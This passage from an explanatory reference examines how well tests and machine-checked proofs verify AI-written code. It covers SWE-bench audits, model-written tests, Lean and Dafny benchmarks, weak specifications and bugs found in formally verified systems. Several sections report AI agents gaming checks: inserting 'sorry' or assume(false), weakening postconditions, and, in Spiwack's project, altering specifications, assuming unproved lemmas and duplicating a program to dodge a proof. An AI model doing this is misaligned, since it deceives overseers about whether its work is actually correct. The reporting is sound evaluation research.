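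Project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, apply stricter standards than the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 patches by AI agents and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they approved only 68 per cent of the human ones. After adjusting for this, METR found that the agents' approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below their test score. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

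The maintainers rejected many of the patches mainly for poor code quality, for instance because a patch was too long or ignored the project's conventions, so the rejections don't mean that half the patches were wrong. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, unlike most human contributors. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Right patches that fail

Tests also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them.

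In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests can check what it does. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide. For example, the developers of SymPy had fixed three faults in the function nthroot_mod at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

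OpenAI selected tasks that o3 often failed, so 59.4 per cent is not the rate for the whole benchmark. It still amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16 per cent, even if every task outside the audit is sound. The research organisation Epoch AI had earlier estimated only 5 to 10 per cent, partly because maintainers had accepted the original fixes. Their acceptance is good evidence that the fixes work, but it doesn't show that the tests accept other solutions.

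METR's maintainers found far fewer false alarms. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and judged that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one task. The sample is small, and the two studies measured different things, since a task can have unfair tests even if the patch that failed them was also wrong.

Unfair tests can even favour models that were trained on the answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of Django. A programmer with only the task description would probably have failed.

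OpenAI therefore recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. One of the main faults was overly strict tests, which can reject good patches. But the agents also found that the tests for 4.1 per cent of all tasks were too weak and could let incomplete solutions pass, and the engineers put this figure at 9.4 per cent.

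Adding tests to a benchmark can only reduce the number of existing patches that pass. This prevents false approvals but risks more false alarms, especially when the new tests come from a single correct solution. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required patches to match details of the developers' fix, and they corrected those tests before reporting their results. Excluding those tasks would still have left 1,683 rejections.

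### Tests from the model that wrote the code

Coding agents often write their own tests, and they then base the expected results on the same interpretation of the task as the program. A model that confuses the smallest circle around three points with the circle through them, as in the experiment by Ron and colleagues, would probably make the same mistake in the expected results, so its incorrect program would pass the tests.

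A model is even less likely to write a useful test when it can see the faulty code. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that only about 3 per cent of the tests that models wrote from faulty code failed on that code and passed on the repaired version. The models also wrote many more tests that treated the bug as correct behaviour when they saw the faulty code than when they saw the repaired code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) likewise found that tests generated after faulty code detect considerably fewer faults than tests generated independently.

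*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example from Java, which has two common types for text, String and StringBuilder. A String's equals method returns false for any StringBuilder, even one with the same characters. If a program compares the two by mistake, a model that writes tests from this program may record false as the expected result. The test will then pass while the bug remains and fail once someone fixes it. Programmers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. In the study, the coverage of tests written from faulty code was only weakly related to whether they found the bug.

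The problem also affects work on whole projects. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), 229 patches written with Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed tests that a model had generated for the same tasks, but 50 of them (22 per cent) failed the developers' tests, which the agent had not seen. With GPT-4o, the share was 33 per cent. The system then revised its patches using the generated tests. After revision, 251 of the Claude patches passed these tests, but 64 of those failed the developers' tests. Revision therefore increased the number of patches that passed the generated tests by 22, but the number that also passed the developers' tests by only 8.

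A generated test can reproduce the reported bug and still misclassify other patches. Wu and colleagues describe a benchmark of 619 tasks. For 59 per cent of them, the best system wrote tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' fix. Its tests also gave the right result on every other patch in the sample, correct or incorrect, for only 9 per cent of the tasks. The benchmark's own tests determined which patches counted as correct, so errors in those tests also affect the 9 per cent figure.

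Writing the tests before the code, from the task description alone, keeps the code from influencing them. But a model that writes both can still misread the description the same way twice. A different model or a person can write the tests instead, but even a separate reviewer that can run code may test the wrong things, as the many false approvals in the BOBA study by Cuadron and Gupta suggest.

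## What a machine-checked proof adds

A machine-checked proof covers every input that the specification permits, including arrays too large for a test machine's memory, whereas tests cover only the inputs that someone ran. Such a proof requires a formal specification and a tool that checks the argument.

### Program verifiers and proof assistants

A program verifier works on code with annotations, such as preconditions (what the caller must guarantee), postconditions (what the program must deliver) and loop invariants. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust. The verifier turns the annotated code into logical statements called obligations, which together imply that the code meets its specification. A solver such as Z3 then tries to prove each one. The programmer doesn't write out the proof, but the annotations serve as hints to the solver.

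A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, needs the proof itself. A person or a model writes it as a series of commands, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of the resulting proof by fixed rules. Here is a complete example in Lean:

```
theorem mid_le (low high : Nat) (h : low ≤ high) :
    low + (high - low) / 2 ≤ high := by omega
```

The theorem is about natural numbers, and omega, an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic, finds a proof and passes it to the kernel. If a bug in omega produced a false step, the kernel would reject the proof. Dafny accepts the solver's answer without a second check of this kind.

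*LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink et al., 2026) points out that proof assistants generally need more explicit proofs than Dafny does, although they also automate some steps. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes explicit steps as an advantage for language models, because a model can see which step failed and revise it. By comparison, a solver is a black box whose failures are hard to diagnose.

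The two approaches can also be combined. A presentation by Lean (2026) lists tools that generate proof obligations from code inside the proof assistant, so the kernel checks the final proof. According to the presentation, this approach has not yet scaled.

### The obligations for binary search

The annotations for Bloch's binary search could look like this, with some of the logic in words:

```
requires   a is sorted
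ensures    if r >= 0, then r < a.length and a[r] == key
ensures    if r < 0, then no element of a equals key

while (low <= high)
    invariant  0 <= low <= high + 1 <= a.length
    invariant  every element before position low is less than key
    invariant  every element after position high is greater than key
    decreases  high - low + 1
```

From these lines and the code, a verifier generates roughly the following obligations.

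| Obligation | Reason it holds |
|---|---|
| The invariant holds at the start. | With low = 0 and high = a.length − 1, there are no elements before low or after high. |
| The calculation of mid stays within 32 bits. | Depends on the formula. |
| mid is a valid position. | It lies between low and high, if the calculation is right. |
| Each pass preserves the invariant. | If a[mid] is less than key, so is everything before it, because a is sorted. The other case is similar. |
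| high − low + 1 shrinks and stays at or above zero. | Each pass that doesn't return removes at least position mid. |
| If the loop ends, key is absent. | low is then high + 1, so every element lies before low or after high. |

The fluent argument for binary search at the beginning of this reference made all these points except the second. A reader can miss an omission like that, but the verifier generates an obligation for every addition in the code. For (low + high) / 2, it is:

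```
known:      0 <= low <= high < a.length <= 2,147,483,647
to prove:   low + high <= 2,147,483,647
```

The solver looks for numbers that fit the first line and violate the second. It might find the values from the earlier example, 1,500,000,000 and 2,000,000,000. The obligation fails, and the verifier rejects the program.

Such numbers satisfy the invariant, but the program may never reach them, so a failed proof obligation can also mean that the invariant is too weak. Here the fault is real, because searching a large enough array does produce a sum above the limit.

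For low + (high − low) / 2, the obligation holds:

```
low <= high                        so  high - low is not negative
low >= 0                           so  high - low <= high, which fits
(high - low) / 2 <= high - low     so  low <= mid <= high
```

The last line also proves that mid is a valid position.

A strict verifier would also flag the method's last line, `return -(low + 1)`, because the addition can overflow. If an array has the maximum length of 2,147,483,647 and `key` is larger than every element, `low` ends at 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 in Java wraps to −2,147,483,648. Negating that gives the same number, which is the correct result. Writing the expression as `-low - 1` gives the same result without overflow.

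The verifier can detect an overflow only if it models 32-bit arithmetic. Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit, so a direct translation of the faulty midpoint calculation into Dafny would pass. Verus checks Rust's own machine integers. According to *A benchmark for vericoding*, the extra work this requires is probably one reason language models succeed less often in Verus.

### Models propose and checkers decide

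With such a tool, a language model can write the code, the invariants and the proof without anyone having to trust its reasoning. The vericoding experiments use a simple loop:

1. The model receives a formal specification with gaps for the code and proof, and fills them in.
2. Ordinary software searches the text for known ways of cheating.
3. Dafny, Verus or Lean checks the file.
4. If the file fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, usually for up to five attempts in total.

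Suppose the model proposes low <= high as an invariant for binary search, which is plausible because the loop runs only while that condition is true. The verifier rejects the file because an invariant must also hold after the last pass, and a search for 20 in [10] ends with low at 1 and high at 0. If the model then tries low <= high + 1, that check passes. The wrong step used up one attempt, but it can't end up in an accepted proof.

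Step 2 is necessary because proof languages let programmers leave work unfinished. In Lean, the word sorry stands in for a missing proof. In Verus, assume(false) tells the tool to assume something impossible, from which anything follows. A model could also weaken the postcondition to "true", which every program satisfies. The experimenters blocked all three. They had also expected models to hide the specification by opening a comment in the gap before it and closing the comment in the gap after it, but no model tried this.

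A rejected file doesn't show that the program is wrong. The program may be correct but have annotations that are too weak, or the solver may have stopped without an answer. To show that a program is wrong, the model needs a counterexample, which a proof assistant can also check.

### How often models succeed

The vericoding benchmark, published in September 2025, tested nine models on more than 2,000 tasks in each language. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which the models produced both a program and an accepted proof.

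| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 67.5 (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9 (GPT-5) | 17.9 (GPT-5) |
| At least one of nine models | 82.2 | 44.3 | 26.8 |
| At least one, on problems from VERINA | 87.3 | 46.8 | 25.4 |

The last row uses largely the same problems in all three languages, so the choice of tool makes a large difference. Dafny leaves most of the proof to a solver, and the Lean prompt gave models few chances to check a proof's progress. Some of the difference may come from translating the specifications between languages. In a sample of successful solutions, about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations.

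Models do better when the program already exists and needs only annotations. On DafnyBench, a collection of 782 such tasks, the best result rose from 68 per cent with Claude 3 Opus in June 2024 to 89 per cent with Claude Opus 4.1.

VERINA has 189 Lean problems, with a median of 9 lines of code. Ye and colleagues found in 2025 that o3, the best general model they tested, wrote correct code for 72.6 per cent of them and a sound, complete specification for 52.3 per cent. It found a proof in a single attempt for only 4.9 per cent. A specialised prover reached 11.2 per cent in one attempt. Letting a model revise its proof up to 64 times with Lean's error messages raised the rate to at most 20.1 per cent.

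Later studies used the same benchmark with more elaborate methods. *WybeCoder* (March 2026) combines an automatic solver with Lean for programs that change variables in loops. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (May 2026) tested several provers on the VERINA problems that its authors had confirmed to be correct. *P³* (August 2026) has a model plan the program and its proof together, because some ways of writing a program make it much easier to prove correct. Amrollahi and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 up to 50 attempts to prove their own programs correct.

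| Study | System | Had to produce | Success on VERINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | o3, one attempt | Proof | 4.9% |
| *A benchmark for vericoding* | Claude Opus 4.1 | Program and proof | 15.3% |
| Amrollahi and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Program and proof | 15.3% |
| Amrollahi and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | Program and proof | 18.5% |
| *WybeCoder* | Solver and Lean, small budget | Program and proof | 55% |
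| *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* | Numina-Lean-Agent, built on Claude Code | Proof | 87% (159 of 183) |
| *P³* | Claude Opus 4.7, ordinary agent | Program and proof | 68.8% |
| *P³* | Claude Opus 4.7, joint planning | Program and proof | 74.6% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. *WybeCoder*, for example, also counts a proof that a task is impossible as a success. But better models can't fully explain the rise. In a smaller test on 20 VERINA problems, Amrollahi and colleagues found that proof success stayed in single digits across a series of models including Opus 4.7, which solved 68.8 per cent of the benchmark when run as an agent. They allowed only ten attempts in that test, and in their main experiment they capped each response at 4,096 tokens, which leaves little room for a long proof. Their argument that models write code far better than they can prove it correct was probably right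 about this set-up, but too pessimistic about what the models can do.

Amrollahi and colleagues also counted the programs left without a verdict. On VERINA, 113 of Opus 4.6's 189 programs passed all the tests, but the model could not prove them correct or incorrect. On VeriBench, a harder set of 153 problems, the same was true of 59 programs, and Opus proved only one correct. It found no counterexamples on either benchmark. The researchers concede that most of the undecided programs are probably correct, but a user who required proofs would still have had to reject them.

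For each of the 161 HumanEval problems in *CLEVER* (2025), the model sees only an English description. It must also write its own formal specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden one, then write a program and prove that it meets the hidden specification. In the vericoding experiments, which supplied the specification, at least one model solved 8.1 per cent of these problems in Lean. By May 2026, Numina-Lean-Agent could prove all 32 of the CLEVER entries that *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* had confirmed to be correct.

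The newest results come from VeriSoftBench, a set of 500 theorems from 23 real Lean repositories on subjects such as compilers, type systems and circuits. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) tested current models on 100 of them, with up to eight samples per theorem.

| Model and effort setting | Proved, of 100 | Proved by a stricter standard | Total cost |
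|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, very high | 100 | 89 | $135 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 99 | 87 | $101 |
| Claude Fable 5, low | 96 | 89 | $157 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, very high | 97 | 86 | $68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 93 | 82 | $69 |

An earlier published result for Gemini 3 Pro was 65. The stricter standard excludes proofs that depend on unproved statements or on results that the kernel did not check itself. Some of these dependencies come from the projects, so the model didn't always introduce them. With Lwin's framework, which adds search tools and a second review, all the configurations in the table reached 100. But GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort proved only 67 when it ran in OpenCode, a different agent program, with the framework but without its search tools.

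The projects are public, so the models may have seen some of the proofs in training. Lwin did not run the other 400 theorems. Each task provided the program, the definitions and the theorem, and the model had to supply a proof. The results don't measure how well a model can design a large program so that it can be proved correct.

### Failures in writing specifications

Verifiers can also test whether a model can state what a program does. For *FormalBench*, Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, gave models 700 short Java programs that they had checked by hand, and asked for formal annotations. One of the programs adds 2 to a number t times. A correct set of annotations, slightly shortened, is:

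```
requires    num >= 0 and t >= 0 and num + 2*t <= 2,147,483,647
ensures     result == num + 2*t

res = num;
for (i = 1; i <= t; i++)  res = res + 2;
    maintaining  res == num + 2*(i-1)
    maintaining  1 <= i <= t+1
    decreasing   t - i + 1
```

The model has to find the formula for res, the exact range of i and the limit that prevents an overflow. A mistake in any of them can make the verifier reject the whole set.

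With a plain request, the best models wrote annotations that the verifier could prove for only about 11 per cent of the programs. The highest rate with any prompt was 16.6 per cent, for DeepSeek-V3. For programs with loops, the rate was below 10 per cent. The common failures were syntax errors, faulty invariants, flawed induction, wrong postconditions and misjudged limits on arithmetic. When the researchers rewrote programs without changing the programs' behaviour, models that had succeeded on the original failed on the new version in 27 to 39 per cent of cases. Prompts tailored to each type of error increased the number of verified specifications by about a quarter.

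Besides low success rates, weak annotations are a concern, because a postcondition of "true" would pass for every program. Le-Cong and colleagues therefore planted faults in the programs and measured how many of them the annotations would catch. For most models, the accepted annotations caught more than 80 per cent. But some scores are based on very few programs. CodeLlama scored 100 per cent on a single program, because its success rate was only 0.1 per cent.

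These models, which include GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and the improvement on VERINA suggests that newer ones would do much better. The types of failure still matter, because a verifier can detect a wrong range for i but not a postcondition that leaves out something the user wanted.

### Bugs that tests and reviews had missed

Amrollahi and colleagues took six bugs from SWE-bench that developers had merged into their projects and later fixed. The projects' tests had accepted the faulty code each time. One was in SymPy's function for derangements, which are rearrangements that leave no element in its original place. The function should compare each candidate with the original list, but it compared it with a sorted copy:

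```
original list:      [1, 0]
sorted copy:        [0, 1]
candidate:          [1, 0]

compared with the copy:      differs in both places, so accepted
compared with the original:  the same in both places, so wrong
```

If the list is already sorted, the two comparisons give the same result and the bug has no effect. The researchers wrote a specification in Lean requiring every accepted candidate to differ from the original list in every position. They proved that the fixed code satisfies this specification and that the old code violates it for the input above.

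The other cases were similar. SymPy classified x⁴ + y² = c as a sum of fourth powers because it checked only the highest exponent. A function in Astropy, an astronomy library, could report that a file was in the FITS format even though its name had the wrong extension. The specifications and code models had a median length of 28 lines.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The researchers already knew about each bug and wrote the specification from the report that described it. A test with the list [1, 0] would also have caught the derangement bug. They chose the six cases from about twenty attempts and modelled the relevant code in Lean instead of verifying the original Python. In one case, their model of the faulty code returns one row of numbers where the real library returns two. The cases show that a short specification can separate wrong code from right code on every input, but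 not that someone writing specifications in advance would have thought of these properties.

Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes previously unknown bugs. The company develops Monad, a blockchain (a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in step). Monad accepts transactions before it has finished executing earlier ones, so it must ensure that each sender will still be able to pay the fee. To do this, it holds up to 10 units of an account's currency in reserve. The company wrote a model of the rules in Rocq and proved that every accepted transaction can pay its fee.

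Engineers found the first bug while writing this proof by hand in July 2025. The design checked only the sender's balance after a transaction, but a transaction can also drain someone else's account. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the old design document and missed this bug but found a different one.

Another bug was in a plan to let users change the size of their reserve. Category Labs tried several models on it.

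| Model | Review only | With a Rocq proof |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | not tried | Found, when asked for a counterexample |
| GPT-5.4 | Found | not tried |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Missed | Found while attempting a proof |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Missed | Found by reading an old proof of another design |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Found | not tried |

The third bug was in the C++ code. Monad executes transactions in parallel and later checks whether the balances it assumed were right. The new reserve check read a balance without properly recording that its result depended on that balance, and a computer on the test network crashed. Opus 4.8 missed the bug in repeated reviews. When given the formal specification and asked for a proof sketch, it missed the bug again and wrote a faulty sketch. It found the bug only when told to look for a counterexample to the specification, and it did so without a finished proof.

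A proof did expose the fourth bug. The company was proving that a C++ function matches its Rocq model when it found that the function reads past the end of one array into the next. The arrays are neighbours in memory, so this looks harmless, but the C++ standard leaves the result undefined. Category Labs shows the danger with a smaller program, condensed here and with other names:

```
struct Row  { int cells[8]; };
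struct Grid { Row rows[2]; };

int clearFirstRow(Grid *g, int last) {
    g->rows[1].cells[0] = 123;
    for (int k = 0; k <= last; k++)
        g->rows[0].cells[k] = 0;
    return g->rows[1].cells[0];
}
```

If last is 8, the final pass writes to cells[8], although the array ends at cells[7]. In memory, this overwrites the 123 with 0. But the compiler may assume that a write to the first row never changes the second, so the optimised program still returned 123, and the compiler gave no warning. A proof of this function would have to show that k < 8 at every write, which is false when last is 8. Opus 4.8 missed the original bug even when the company specifically asked it to look for undefined behaviour.

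Category Labs ran few trials and says the sample is too small for firm conclusions. A proof attempt takes a model far longer than a review, and nobody tested whether an equally long review would have found as much. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is also one-sided, because Category Labs selected bugs it already knew. In the review where the model missed the undefined behaviour, it found a bug in an unrelated function that nobody had proved correct.

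### What proofs cost

Machine-checked proofs have traditionally taken a lot of work. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel verified in 2009, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Category Labs' first proof about the reserve took four person-weeks, and the company estimates that it would take less than one person-week with today's agents. Lwin's models proved theorems for about 70 cents to $1.60 each when they worked without extra tools.

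Larger proofs still need people. Lwin used GPT-6 Astra to complete a proof of 28,600 lines in 233 files about a formal language, the calculus of constructions, but an operator gave strategic guidance and restarted the work after failures. Category Labs finds that agents often need days for a proof. They can also spend days going in circles trying to prove a false statement, then find a counterexample immediately when asked for one. The company now asks for counterexamples first and attempts a proof only when the model finds none.

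The company's proofs also don't yet cover the whole system. Category Labs' *Formal Verification* says that the Rust half of the reserve mechanism is still unproved. The proof about parallel execution covers an older version of the code, which the engineers had simplified by changing how it manages memory.

### Meyer's case for joining generation with proof

Meyer argues that large programs need proof because errors multiply. He takes a calculation from Edsger Dijkstra's notes on structured programming. If each of N modules is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the whole program is correct with probability p^N:

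```
p = 0.999, N = 1,000:    0.999^1,000 = 37%
p = 0.999, N = 5,000:    0.999^5,000 = 0.7%
```

A model that is right 999 times out of 1,000 would be impressive in translation or image analysis, where an occasional error is tolerable. If it wrote the modules of a large program with that accuracy, at least one would probably be faulty. Meyer accepts that such faults matter little in casual software such as a demonstration, whose author can avoid the inputs that crash it. He is concerned with business software and with systems where a failure could be catastrophic.

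The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If the same misunderstanding tends to spoil many modules at once, the faults are concentrated in fewer programs, and more programs are entirely correct. Many faults also never affect a user. But the argument holds without the exact percentages, and it explains why proof combines well with unreliable generation. A verifier checks each module against its own contract (its preconditions and postconditions) and relies only on the contracts of the modules it calls. If the verifier proves 900 of the 1,000 modules and the contracts are right, only the other 100 can contain errors, and the probability that all of those are correct is 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent.

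Meyer describes a cycle in which a programmer specifies a little, implements a little, runs the verifier and corrects whichever is wrong, since he does not expect anyone to get both the specification and the code right in one go. He proposes "vibe-contracting", in which models would suggest contracts and loop invariants as well as code, and a proof tool would check at every step that these agree. Many programmers find invariants daunting, and a model's wrong suggestions do little harm because the tool rejects them.

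Meyer wrote this in 2025, when he said that the potential of models for writing invariants was still largely unrealised. Later results on VERINA and on real Lean projects support him. They give less support to another of his hopes, which concerns the danger he and his colleagues call a hallucination loop. In this loop, a plausible suggestion sends a programmer down a wrong path and each confident improvement leads further astray. A proof tool stops the resulting error from being accepted, but it did not get the agents at Category Labs out of the loop, and they spent days on false theorems.

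## What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that a proof checker makes it safe to let a language model write proofs. He considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker, because the checker is small and itself verified. He expects programmers to stop reading generated code, much as they already ignore the machine code a compiler produces. He thinks the hard part will then be the specification, since somebody has to know whether the proved properties are the ones people care about. He still sees this as progress, because a specification is far quicker to write than a proof.

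Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, tried this way of working on a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values satisfying a logical formula. He wrote the specifications in Rocq and left nearly all the code and all the proofs to a coding agent. The agent was good at proofs. It added missing lemmas (auxiliary statements) in other files without being told to, and it usually gave a helpful counterexample when it decided a statement was unprovable.

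The specifications caused more trouble. The solver's specification was simple, but proving it required an invariant of about 50 lines, and Spiwack at first forgot parts of it. The code that reads the formulas had no clear specification. He also had to read the generated code, because a specification of the result doesn't cover how the program computes it, and the agent's code was often slow. He thinks he would have finished sooner by writing the program by hand without a proof, although writing both the program and the proof by hand would have taken much longer. Spiwack presents this as only one small project.

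His experience also exposes a gap in Kleppmann's argument. The agent altered specifications and assumed lemmas instead of proving them, and once it duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a revised version was correct. Nobody has to trust the model's reasoning as long as the statement to be proved is fixed. If the model can change the statement, a proof that passes the check shows only that the model found something it could prove. Formal statements can also be written as carelessly as any other code.

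### Specifications that are too weak

Suppose the specification of a sorting program is "the output is sorted". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. For the input [3, 1, 3], the table lists four outputs, of which only the last is correct, and shows which of them satisfy each of four increasingly strict specifications.

| The output must be sorted and | [] | [1, 3] | [1, 1, 3] | [1, 3, 3] |
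|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing more | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| contain the same values as the input | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| also have the same length | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| contain each value as often as the input does | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |

The third specification sounds complete, and a reader could easily approve it. A specification that is too weak is harder to notice than one that is too strong, because it makes the proof easier. If the specification were too strong and required each element to be larger than the one before, no program could satisfy it for [3, 1, 3], and every attempt at a proof would fail.

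A real example comes from lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* prints one of its main theorems, condensed here:

```
if data has fewer than 1,073,741,824 bytes, then
    decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy this theorem, although they compress nothing. The theorem also covers only data that `compress` produced, and an attacker would send other data. The library has further proofs about its compression method, so it doesn't depend on this theorem alone. But someone who read only "decompression is the exact inverse of compression" might assume that the proof covers damaged files.

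### Preconditions that no useful input meets

A proof can also be valid but vacuous, meaning that it covers no case of interest. Suppose a search routine requires an array in increasing order without duplicates, and the programmer leaves out part of the condition:

```
intended:   for all positions i < j,     a[i] < a[j]
written:    for all positions i and j,   a[i] < a[j]
```

If the array has at least one element, i and j can both be 0, and the written condition then requires a[0] < a[0], so only an empty array meets the condition. A routine that always returns −1 for "not found" would pass verification, because an empty array never contains the key.

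A proof assistant can also accept a lemma whose hypothesis is false. A participant in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2022) gives a lemma with the hypothesis 1 = 2 and the conclusion 3 = 4. Lean accepts it because anything follows from a false hypothesis. Lean also reports that the lemma uses no axioms, because 1 = 2 is a hypothesis in the lemma's statement.

Verified code that calls the search routine would expose the mistake, because the verifier requires a proof that the precondition holds at every call. Calls from unverified code are not checked this way. A simple safeguard is to evaluate the precondition on an ordinary input, such as the array [10, 20, 30], which fails the condition as written.

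### Unproved assumptions

An axiom is a statement that a proof assistant accepts without proof. Anyone can add one, even a false one:

```
axiom below (n : Nat) : n < 1000
theorem wrong : 5000 < 1000 := below 5000
```

The kernel accepts the theorem because it follows from the axiom. Lean's *Axioms* explains that Lean records which axioms each proof depends on, so the command `#print axioms wrong` would list `below`. According to Lean's instructions, a sound proof should list only three standard axioms. `sorryAx` means that the theorem, or something it relies on, is unfinished. `Lean.trustCompiler` means that part of the proof relies on running compiled code.

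A user who looks only at the editor can miss all this, because Lean's blue double check marks appear even when a theorem depends on an unfinished proof elsewhere. Listing the axioms that a proof depends on would expose a shortcut like the one Spiwack's agent took when it assumed lemmas instead of proving them.

The list of axioms a proof uses doesn't show whether someone has changed the theorem itself. Rute (2025) proposed a tool that would also compare each submitted theorem with a reference copy. He did not want the tool to rely on Lean's command for listing axioms, because that command is part of the user interface and may have bugs.

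### When the formal model differs from the machine

A proof about a program applies to a mathematical model of it, which can differ from the program that runs. The simplest mismatch is in arithmetic, such as when someone applies a proof about unlimited integers to Java's 32-bit integers. Libraries and compilers can also differ from their models.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a mismatch in Lean's function for cutting a piece out of a string. The company asked for one byte at an enormous position in a string containing the words "a truly marvelous proof":

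```
logical definition:    returns ""
compiled code:         returns the whole string
```

Lean can use either result in a proof. Together they imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 had the fault, which was outside the kernel's rules. The proof used native_decide, a command that adds the compiler to the trusted base, and the list of axioms included an extra entry for it.

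Developers can choose which software to trust, but they usually have to trust some. The presentation by Lean describes SampCert, which generates random noise for a data-privacy service at Amazon. Its developers use their own program, rather than Lean's compiler, to convert the proved code into the version that runs, so they have to trust that program instead.

### Where the bugs were in three studies

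Three studies went looking for bugs in software that came with machine-checked proofs. The table counts what they found, leaving out CompCert's crashes.

| Software | Proved part | Specification or formal model | Unproved code | Tools and runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three distributed systems (2017) | 0 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| CompCert, a C compiler (2011) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| lean-zip (2026) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

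*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, research systems that keep copies of data on several computers. The developers had proved that the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, work as specified. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for errors in these protocols and found none.

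They found eleven bugs in the layer that connects the proved code to the network and the disk. For example, when Verdi saved a new snapshot of its data, it deleted the old one before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps could lose data. Another bug is harder to classify. A function generated from proved code ran out of memory for nested calls when one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function was correct, but the proof did not cover how much memory it needed.

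One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a server that receives a duplicate of the request "add 1" should still add 1 only once. IronFleet handled duplicates correctly, but its specification did not require this, so the program still passed verification after the researchers changed seven lines to disable duplicate handling. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correct behaviour left duplicates to the application. The other specification bug was a check in Chapar that could never fail, because it repeated the condition of the if statement around it.

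The most alarming bug was in IronFleet's build tool, which runs the verifier and reads its output. If the solver crashed, the tool read the line that said there were no errors and stopped before the line that recorded the crash. It then reported success for any program, even one that asserted "false". The solver supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries.

**CompCert.** Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random C programs with a tool called Csmith, compiled them with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs in total. CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof, miscompiled this function:

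```
int bar(unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }
```

The expression 1 && x is either 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and the function should return 1. CompCert's version returned 0, as it would if the compiler had treated −1 as the unsigned number 4,294,967,295. This bug and five like it were in the first stage of the compiler, which nobody had proved correct. The main developer later extended the proof to cover more of that stage.

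In two other cases, CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, although the instruction can hold only values from −32,768 to 32,767. The formal model of the processor did not include this limit. The next tool in the chain rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle stage of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's after about six years of processor time. According to a response to *Trust, But Verify*, later tests with Csmith exposed missing cases in versions 2.0 and 2.1 that made the compiler stop with an internal error. Such a failure is inconvenient, but it doesn't give the user a wrong program.

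*Lean proved this program was correct* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a Claude agent attacked lean-zip's code after the theorems and documentation had been removed. The agent ran about 106 million tests in about 19 hours. The first bug was in the archive reader, which had never been proved correct. A 156-byte file can falsely list the size of its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and lean-zip crashes when it tries to reserve that much memory.

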